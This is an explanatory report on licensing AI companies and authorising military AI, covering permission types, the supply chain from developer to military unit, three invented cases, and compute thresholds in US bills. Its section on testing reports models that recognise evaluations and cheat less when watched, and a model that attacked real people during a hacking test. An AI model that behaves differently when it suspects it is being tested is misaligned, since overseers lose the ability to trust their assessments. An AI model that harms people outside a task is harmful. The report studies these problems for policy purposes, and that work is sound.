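# Licensing AI companies and authorising military AI: options for a national or international oversight body

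## What a licence is, and what counts as military AI

Under a licensing system, a business must get a public authority's permission before it carries on some activity, and can lose that permission later. Governments license nuclear operators, drug manufacturers and doctors. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argued for licensing high-risk artificial intelligence (AI), and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in May 2023 for a government agency to license AI companies, as *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) records.

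Diplomats and soldiers, meanwhile, have been arguing about who must approve an AI system before armed forces use it. Since 2013, states have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. From 2023 the discussion widened to include software for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025). Reports that such software was being used in Gaza and Ukraine made the issue urgent.

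The debates over licensing AI companies and authorising military AI overlap because one model can have both civilian and military uses. A company may train a general-purpose model for office workers and students, and a year later a military headquarters may be using it to plan operations. A company licence would apply before anyone knows all the model's uses, while approval of a military system comes when the use is known but the model already exists. Whether a single authority could sensibly grant both depends on what each permission involves.

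### Four kinds of permission

The law uses the word "license" loosely. In the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, it covers a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership or statutory exemption, so nearly any permission an agency can give is a license. The Act's definition of an agency excludes military authority in the field in time of war, so a commander's approval of a weapon in those conditions would not count as licensing under the Act. Job titles mislead too. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who must hold the certificate before providing certain services in a nursing home, so the certificate is in effect a licence. A scheme to "certify" AI companies could likewise be a licensing scheme.

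Three questions distinguish types of permission, whatever they are called: whether the applicant must wait for approval, whether the permission applies to a company or a system, and whether the authority can revoke it.

| Permission | Wait for a yes? | Attaches to | Can the authority withdraw it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No | A company | There is no judgement to withdraw | US arms maker |
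| Certification | Only if another rule demands the certificate | A product, company or country | Yes | Aircraft type |
| Authorisation | Yes | One system, for one stated use | Yes | Medicine in the EU |
| Licence | Yes | A company and its activity | Yes | British nuclear site |

Registration is a duty to tell the authority who you are and what you do. An American arms maker must register with the State Department even if it never exports, and making a single defence article is enough to trigger the duty, according to the rules reproduced in FindLaw's *Registration requirements* as of January 2025. Registration gives the government information but does not give the firm a right to export, although a firm generally cannot get an export licence without registering first. The form also covers criminal charges against directors and senior officers, according to the eCFR, the online edition of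 US federal regulations.

Certification is a finding that something meets a standard. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft, it must find that the design meets the airworthiness rules and has no feature that makes it unsafe for its category. The regulations in the eCFR require the flight tests to include at least 300 hours of operation if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft. The certificate covers the design, and its holder may transfer it to another company. It lasts until the holder surrenders it, the FAA suspends or revokes it, or it reaches an end date set by the FAA.

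Whether someone needs a certificate before they can act depends on the surrounding rules. The National Governors Association defines occupational certification as voluntary. In aviation, however, a company may not build new aircraft under a type certificate unless it holds the certificate or has an agreement with the holder. The assessment behind the certificate may be equally strict in both cases.

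Authorisation is approval of one system for one stated use. In the EU, for example, no company may put a medicine on the market until that medicine has an authorisation. Most innovative medicines take a central route, which the European Medicines Agency describes in *The European regulatory system for medicines*. The agency's scientists assess the product, and the European Commission grants or refuses the authorisation and can later amend or suspend it. Manufacturers need a separate licence from the member state where they operate. So a drug company in good standing can still have a product refused. The EU also does something close to certifying whole countries: it drops one of its import checks on active ingredients for countries whose supervision of manufacturers it has examined and found equivalent.

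A licence is permission that a company must hold before it carries on an activity. It comes with conditions, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it. In Great Britain, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor until the Office for Nuclear Regulation has licensed a named company to do so at that site. The regulator describes the process in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). The licence typically carries 36 standard conditions. It cannot be transferred, and a change of ownership requires a new one. The regulator first assesses the organisation and the site, and may grant the licence before it has the safety report on which construction depends. It can then use the conditions to delay building work until it is satisfied with that report. A licence can therefore require further approvals for particular steps, which matters for AI because one developer may train many models.

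Licensing AI would determine who may engage in the activity at all. Unlike a register of models, it would take effect before release and include a way to remove a product from the market, as *AI Model Registries* (2024) explains. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* describes licensing and prohibition as closely related, because the activity stays unlawful until the applicant has proved its case. That is accurate but incomplete, since the nuclear example suggests that the effect of licensing depends heavily on what the applicant has to prove, and when.

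A licensing law also needs a definable activity. Nebraska considers licensing most appropriate for an occupation only if, among other conditions, the law can easily distinguish its work from that of other regulated professions. Proposals for AI often try to single out frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, by using a compute threshold. The rule then applies to models whose training takes more than a set number of operations (FLOP).

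### From developer to unit

Much of the innovation behind military AI comes from companies, research laboratories and academia (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2025). A simplified supply chain has four steps. A developer trains a model and sells access to it. A contractor adapts the model, for instance by adding military data and connecting it to maps and sensors. A defence ministry buys the product and tests it. A military unit then uses the product, which continues to receive updates while it is in use.

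A state could require permission at any of these points:

- Before training or release, the developer might need a licence.
- Before the model goes to a customer abroad, the developer might need an export licence.
- Before the contractor starts work, it might have to register, as arms makers do, or hold a licence of its own.
- Before the ministry adopts the product, officials might have to certify its safety and, if it is a weapon, carry out a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare.
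- Before the unit uses the product, a senior official might have to authorise that use.
- After a substantial update, someone might have to authorise it again.

Each authority along the chain sees a different part of the system. A regulator that licenses the developer can inspect the training and the company's security, but may not know what a contractor will build. The ministry knows the intended use, but may never see the training data.

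Earlier approvals do not remove the need for later ones. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a system that meets the criteria for deployment in a desert but cannot be assumed to perform as well in snow. Combining AI components into a larger system can also cause failures through the way the components interact. Performance may change with new data too, so the researchers want continuous evaluation and repeated legal reviews instead of a single test at purchase. They say the aim is to give the authorities enough evidence to authorise a system's use in specific contexts, which is authorisation in the narrow sense. A general certificate of quality would not replace it.

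Updates are difficult to handle for the same reason. In aviation, a manufacturer needs a new type certificate if the FAA finds a design change so extensive that it requires a substantially complete new investigation. It is much harder to say when a retrained model has become a different model. Requiring a fresh authorisation for every update may leave units with old software that has known faults, but if no update needs one, the system in use will soon differ from the one the ministry approved.

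### Weapons, advice and office work

Armed forces use AI for far more than weapons. Persi Paoli and colleagues list command, intelligence, autonomy in vehicles and cyber operations, logistics, training and administration. They count even finance software as part of the military domain when armed forces use it. The scope of that domain also varies by country. Some armies help with policing, border protection and disaster relief, while others only fight, so the same program for planning relief flights might be military in one country and civil in another.

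For deciding what needs permission, the most useful division is by what the software does to the decision to use force.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. A drone that flies itself to an area but leaves the decision to fire to its operator does not qualify. States in the CCW talks have not agreed on the exact wording, which would determine which weapons a future treaty covers. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that India, Japan and Singapore were among the states that wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. They feared that leaving out "identify" would bring in guided missiles. Most other states, including New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, replied that selecting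 a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the category too narrow.

A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions, but a person formally makes the decision. It might identify high-value targets, compare plans of attack, or combine blast radius with population density to estimate the danger to civilians. Operators may accept its recommendations without question, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A software error can then lead to an unlawful attack that a rule covering only autonomous weapons would not address.

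Office uses include recruitment, procurement, finance and routine drafting. Mistakes here seldom kill anyone directly. An adversary may still attack these systems, because an armed force that cannot pay, supply or assign its people cannot mobilise. That risk is mostly a reason for good security, and only a weak reason to require a minister to approve each tool.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how differently the same permission can work.

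In Case A, military planning staff use a commercial frontier model to summarise reports, draft orders and compare plans. The product is much the same as the one civilian customers use, and a licence for the developer would clearly cover it. Authorisation is harder to apply because staff can use the model for so many purposes. An officer might ask it to shorten a memo, which is office work, and then ask which bridge to destroy, which turns the same software, unchanged, into a decision-support system. Any approval for a stated use would have to set conditions for the users as well as the software.

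In Case B, a contractor builds target-recommendation software on the same model. The software combines drone video, intercepted messages and maps to produce a ranked list of possible targets, and an officer accepts or rejects each one. The ministry has a definite system and a definite use to authorise, but it can learn little about the contractor's additions from the developer's licence. The developer, the contractor, the ministry or the officer could be to blame for a bad recommendation. Whether Article 36 requires a weapons review is also debatable, because it depends on whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

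Case C is a drone with a small model on board. After launch it identifies, selects and attacks vehicles with no further action by a person, so it is an autonomous weapon under either side's wording in the CCW. Much of its military appeal is that it can keep working when the enemy jams its communications, but nobody can call it back once the link is lost. Its model is probably far too small to reach a compute threshold meant for frontier developers. Company licensing is therefore most likely to miss this system, the only one of the three that attacks without a human decision. Case A, by contrast, has a very capable model that is far removed from the decision to fire.

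No single body in the surveys by Persi Paoli and colleagues or Bruun and colleagues both licenses AI companies and authorises military AI. Civil AI laws commonly exclude defence, and defence ministries approve their own weapons, as the Pentagon does under its directive on autonomy. In 2025, Persi Paoli and colleagues found no intergovernmental process devoted to military AI as a whole. Bruun and colleagues treat military and civilian AI as separate tracks of diplomacy. They report that UN members agreed during 2025 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026 and to set up a scientific panel on AI. Neither step creates a power to permit or forbid anything. Their account ends with 2025, so it does not cover whether any government has created or proposed a combined body since.

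## The argument for requiring permission in advance

Governments already have criminal law, civil courts and inspectors, so they need a reason to make companies or armed forces wait for approval as well. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Some harms from AI are too large, or too hard to reverse, to leave to penalties afterwards.
2. An authority can tell an acceptable system from an unacceptable one before anyone uses it.
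3. The requirement reaches the developers and armed forces that could cause the harm.
4. The delay and lost competition cost less than the harm avoided.

If one premise is weak, the others are harder to satisfy. For example, if half of all dangerous systems are never submitted to the authority, and its tests catch half of those that are, the requirement stops a quarter of all dangerous systems but still delays every safe system that is submitted.

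### Harm that penalties cannot repair

Governments have often regulated a technology only after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the FAA, which the United States created in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. They think waiting for a disaster could be fatal with AI that exceeds human intelligence and pursues goals its makers did not intend, because there may be no recovery from the first one.

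Not everyone accepts that forecast as a basis for law. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), written by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the apocalypse as hypothetical and says more ordinary problems will matter long before it. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not AI is involved.

However, the premise does not depend on superintelligence. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If a model did contribute to an epidemic, damages would not bring back the dead, and the developer would probably run out of money long before it had paid them in full. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Proponents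 of building obedience to the law into AI systems consider liability inadequate where the stakes are high, violations are hard to detect and legal immunities protect the wrongdoer, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025).

All three conditions are common in war. The victims of a mistaken strike are often foreigners who cannot find out what software the attacker used, and states have broad immunity in each other's courts. Because armed forces may lawfully kill, irreversibility alone is a weak argument for requiring permission. The relevant harm is an unlawful or mistaken attack, or a war that would not otherwise have started. A single drone of the kind in Case C might kill a handful of people by mistake, but every drone with the same model could repeat the error. Parties to Additional Protocol I already accept the need for advance checks on weapons, which they must review before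 use. That principle is harder to apply to the planning assistant in Case A, because a misleading summary can contribute to a disaster without anyone tracing the disaster back to it.

### What tests can establish

The argument for requiring permission in advance depends heavily on how good the tests are. If an applicant has to prove that a model is safe, and no test can prove that, the licensing requirement amounts to a ban. If the authority approves any model that passes a weak test, the licence is a formality that may give the public false confidence.

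Assessments of frontier models are poor. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, states that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment." Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, stop distinguishing between models when many of them score near the top. Red teams, whose members deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can adapt to the system they are testing, but Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. The system may also change after the test if it is retrained or if a customer adds tools and permissions.

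A newer problem is that models often recognise tests. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own investigations found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research found the same ability to recognise evaluations in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Monitoring models after release may not solve this, because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, based on its pre-release tests.

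A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere, so its suspicion alone does not show how far the results are wrong. The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one experiment in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between the conditions compared, and another in which models' stated suspicions had limited effect on what they did. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. Its predecessor's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

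In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which the model met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

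A regulator cannot simply mark down every test score on the assumption that models behave better when observed. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences. Something close to this happened in July 2026, during a hacking test by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

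*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside organisation has already declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company hardly estimates the direction or size of the changes in the model's choices. A licensing authority would have to ask about both.

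Tests do establish some narrower facts. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it is able to do that task, although *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this is little evidence of when it would try. Tests can also compare safeguards. The AI Security Institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules, and the time they took to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

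Testing is thus a better basis for refusing a model, or for attaching conditions, than for declaring it safe. It is enough for a licence that requires stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability, but not for one meant to guarantee to the public that a model is harmless.

Military systems with a narrow purpose are easier to judge. Testers can put the drone in Case C on a range and count how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in snow, at dusk or under camouflage nets. Its small model is unlikely to detect that it is being tested. But an enemy will change what the targets look like. In Case B the ministry can compare the software's rankings with targets already known to be genuine, though it also has to test the officers, who may trust the rankings too much.

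Case A has all the problems of the civilian frontier model. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 language models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts covered every combination of high and low chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" but were otherwise identical to the other half. Adding this sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models.

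Adding a sentence that stated the test's purpose also changed which factors most influenced the models' choices. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support; there was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths. Chupilkin does not infer deception, and the scenarios are far simpler than military staff work. Still, the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the models were told what the test was for. A ministry that bought a planning assistant because of its results on an openly labelled ethics test could find that it weighs these factors differently in use.

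### Developers and armies outside the rule

In 2023, Altman proposed licensing AI work above a certain scale of capability. Brookings replied that smaller models, which are free to download and modify, would leave a huge gap in the protection. The FCC catches unlicensed radio broadcasters by sending out vans with direction-finding equipment, and once closed down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. This method wouldn't work for copied AI models because they don't emit a signal.

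This objection is strongest against a licence for users and weaker against a licence for the original developer. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its publisher has to train it first, and training a frontier model takes a company of some size. An authority could require that company to get permission before publication. Afterwards it could suspend the licence but could not recall the copies, which is a good reason to decide beforehand. A threshold based on scale would still miss some dangerous software. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, and such specialised tools need not be frontier models.

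Foreign developers are harder to regulate. A country can forbid an unlicensed company to sell in its market, but it cannot stop that company from training a model abroad or posting the weights online. This matters less in the United States, where a licence would cover several of the leading developers directly. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) argues that overly strict rules in Britain might deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing the risk worldwide, while doing nothing would leave the government few tools to protect them. A licence that slowed only the leading domestic developers might also let less careful rivals overtake them. Supporters can answer that a national rule still prevents accidents by the companies it covers, even though it does not control the technology as a whole.

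In principle, a permission requirement can cover an entire armed force, because a ministry can order every unit to use only authorised systems, but it does not bind the enemy. Whether that defeats the requirement depends on its purpose. A state that wants to keep its own drones from attacking ambulances or its own troops still has reason to check them, even if its enemies do not check theirs. If the aim is to prevent an arms race, a rule that binds only one side achieves little, and under a treaty states would also need a way to verify each other's compliance.

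### The cost of waiting

Brookings objects to licensing mainly because it makes established companies richer by keeping rivals out. The Brookings author, who oversaw more than three million FCC licences to use the airwaves, concluded that commercial licensing had created near-monopolies, whose holders used their economic power to get their public-interest duties weakened. AI companies could capture their regulator in the same way.

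The analogy is flawed because, as the article itself notes, airwaves are scarce and AI models are not. The FCC had to choose between broadcasters whose signals would interfere with each other, whereas an AI authority could license every applicant that met the standard. Applying would still be a greater financial burden for a small firm than for Google. Exempting small firms would reduce that burden, but it would also let more systems through unexamined.

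Critics also cite American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and after 1978 utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Defenders of the regulator reply that demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. They can add that projects struggled even after they were licensed. In 2012 the Commission licensed two reactors in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The Georgia pair entered service years late, in 2023 and 2024, and the owners of the South Carolina pair abandoned them in 2017 as costs rose sharply. Licensing alone is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of new reactors, though the regulator may still bear some responsibility, because safety rules can raise building costs long after a licence is granted.

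For AI, the burden of waiting for approval depends largely on when the wait occurs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that frontier training runs are long, expensive and planned well ahead. An official review could therefore overlap with the planning. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed in July 2026 that companies submit models up to thirty days before release. A month's wait is tolerable for most products, but a year's could make a model obsolete. Mark and Scher, who favour approval in principle, fear that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

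A Patriot missile battery's failure in 1991 supports arguments both for and against requiring permission in advance, although the Patriot was not AI. In February of that year, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the area had a timing error that grew the longer the system ran, and after more than 100 hours it was looking for the missile in the wrong place. Longer trials might have exposed the fault before the war. But the Army had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack, and a slow approval process for it would have prolonged the danger.

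### Liability, disclosure and audits

Each of the main alternatives to permission gives up one of the four premises.

The case for relying on liability instead assumes that penalties after the harm are adequate. Companies can release what they like but must pay for any damage, and insurers may require precautions before covering them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. Those losses are far smaller than the losses from an epidemic, which could exceed both the policy's limit and the company's assets. Liability is even less effective against a defence ministry.

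Under a disclosure rule, the developer publishes its tests and its plans for managing risk, and others draw their own conclusions. This approach does not assume that an authority can judge a system in advance. Bengio and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both require companies to share some information of this kind. Disclosure places little burden on developers and builds up evidence, but it does not stop them from going ahead with a system. Military secrecy would also keep much of the information from the public, although a ministry could still disclose it to a parliamentary committee.

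Under standards with audits, the option closest to what Brookings recommends, every provider must meet the standard and a regulator punishes those that fail, but nobody has to wait for a licence. Choosing this option means dropping the claim that the benefits of excluding companies outweigh the drawbacks. It covers more companies than a licence for the largest developers would. However, the first violation may come before the first audit, which is acceptable for a biased recruitment tool but much less so for the drone in Case C. If the law requires companies to pass the audit before release, it is again requiring permission in advance.

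A government can also phase in the requirement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. This gives the science of testing time to improve, but a model capable of irreversible harm may be developed while the law still requires only notification.

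## Licensing the developer

In September 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for licensing AI developers. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. Licensees would have to register information about their models and run programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit licensees.

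Congress never enacted the framework. The one-page document did not specify how powerful a model had to be to require a licence, whether a company needed permission before training or only before release, or how a company could challenge a refusal. Later proposals differ widely on these points, and some drop the licence altogether.

### Counting operations

Hawley and Blumenthal have dropped their own licensing proposal. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (S. 2938), which Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply to systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, with red teams and, where feasible, independent assessors, according to Congress Docket. Developers that stay out of the programme could not deploy their systems, and the text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each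 day of a violation. Testing would be compulsory, but a developer that cooperated fully and did badly in the tests could still release its model. Even this weaker bill has little support. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows only one cosponsor among the 28 members of the committee considering it.

A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently prohibit superintelligence. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department, effectively a licence, to build or sell advanced AI.

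The sponsors' summary of the bill sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Hawley's figure. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary could redefine "advanced" as the technology changes. Under Hawley's bill, Congress would have to approve a new threshold.

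A threshold set at a fixed number of operations goes out of date, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations and legislatures are slow to revise it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also describes political institutions as slow. But under the Sanders–Casar bill, whoever changes the threshold also decides who risks prison by crossing it. An adjustable threshold is easier to defend if the secretary has to publish reasons for each change and give companies notice.

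Lawmakers count operations largely because a developer can estimate the number before training begins. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or image on which the model trains. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. With illustrative figures, the three test cases come out as follows.

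| Training | N | D | C = 6ND | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the frontier model | 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, by 2% |
| Case B: the contractor's further training of that model | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10²² | No | No |
| Case C: the drone's vision model | 5 × 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | No | No |

In Case A the developer only just crosses the threshold in Hawley's bill. If it stopped training at 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens, it would use 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the bill, yet hardly any users could tell the two models apart. Developers also use many operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, and a law has to specify how to count those operations.

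In Case B, the contractor's own training uses about 0.06% of the computation that went into the original model. Whether the contractor needs a licence depends on whether the law adds the original computation to the contractor's. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, which address a similar question, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. The contractor's training falls far below that threshold, even though it turns an office assistant into targeting software.

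Training the drone's model in Case C takes about 34 million times fewer operations than training the frontier model. One graphics card sustaining 4 × 10¹³ operations a second could train it in about 21 hours. A licensing threshold set for frontier developers would not cover the drone's maker, and lowering it far enough to do so would also require students and hobbyists to get licences.

### Capability, use or customer

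The Sanders–Casar bill has another trigger, based on what a system can do. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such a rule directly targets the danger and does not weaken as training gets cheaper. However, nobody can test a system before it is built, so the rule is a poor way to decide who needs permission to train.

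A ban on superintelligence is also hard to word. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. Stan reports that the bill itself covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system exactly as capable as a person would therefore be illegal under the summary's definition but possibly legal under the bill's.

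The list of precursor traits causes more trouble. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the list covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that its first example is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. The bill's sponsors also described today's models as able to automate research. Reason is a libertarian magazine and the article attacks the bill, but its reading of the text is reasonable. If leading models already have a forbidden trait, the new department would have few frontier developers left to charter.

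The 2023 framework used a model's purpose as a trigger for licensing. A law could add military target selection to the list of high-risk purposes, alongside facial recognition. It would then cover the contractor in Case B and the drone maker in Case C, however small their models. It would help less with Case A, because that developer sells a general tool and may never learn that an officer has asked it which bridge to destroy.

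A licence requirement could also depend on the company's size. The summary of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte lists "large frontier developer" as a separate defined term, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets a similar threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Such thresholds spare start-ups a burden they can hardly bear. For military drones, they may exempt the wrong companies, because a start-up can make a drone that kills people.

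The simplest option may be to require a licence from any company that supplies AI to an armed force, much as American arms makers already have to register. A contract is easier to identify than a capability, and all three cases involve a contract. On its own, this rule would be too broad because it would include payroll software. A developer whose model reaches the ministry through a reseller also may not know who the customer is. The rule would work better if it also depended on what the software does. A law could license companies that supply armed forces with software for choosing or attacking targets, and rely on the compute threshold to cover the developer in Case A.

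### What the applicant has to show

An application would probably centre on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Nuclear operators already write them. In Case A, the company might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a pathogen. It could show that the model lacks the knowledge or, if the model has it, that the safeguards withstand determined attackers. Officials would then look for gaps in the argument. Given how poor testing is, a safety case is more suitable than a pass mark because the company has to explain why its tests deserve trust.

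The applicant would also need to show that it can protect the model's weights, because suspending a licence does not recover stolen copies, just as it does not recover published ones. The authority would want to know who inside the company can access the weights and how quickly the company would detect an intrusion.

Incident reports let an authority correct a mistaken decision. California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California imposes this duty without licensing developers. A licensing authority that received the same report could also immediately tighten the conditions of the company's licence.

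The Sanders–Casar bill is the most demanding proposal on access for inspectors. According to Wilkins, companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The sponsors want the agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. Officials could not do this with documents alone. But an agency with access to every leading developer's weights and trade secrets would be a prime target for foreign spies, and would have to meet the security standard it set for the companies.

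### Chips, training and release

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum on American law, describes a scheme in which the government would track and license the hardware for making frontier models, track and license the creation of the models, and license their dissemination.

Chips are the easiest of these to police because they are physical objects and few companies make the most advanced ones. But an official who approves a sale of chips knows almost nothing about the models that will run on them. Before training, the developer can describe its plans, security and intended tests, but there is no model to examine. A regulator can test the finished model before release, but by then someone may have stolen it, or the company may have been using it internally for months.

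The Sanders–Casar bill combines the later stages by requiring firms to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, Roll Call reports. Its ban on precursor traits also covers systems that a company uses only internally. This would close the gap in oversight before release, but it would involve officials in a company's day-to-day research.

The memorandum broadly concludes that a US president could not set up such a scheme without Congress. The boldest route it considers is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, officials could use it to reserve scarce chips for companies that met licensing requirements. The memorandum describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act and adds that no government has used the allocation power since the end of the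 Cold War. It rates export controls as more promising, and in June 2026 the US government imposed an export licence requirement on AI models.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei accepts many of these measures but considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation built on five principles. Three would require developers to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. One of the other two would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without people, and the other would slow frontier development generally.

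A developer could meet every requirement for risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators and still release its model without asking anyone. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. These requirements correspond to the evidence and inspection in a licensing system, but they do not include a decision to grant or refuse a licence. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily, but the public has no assurance that a voluntary arrangement will last.

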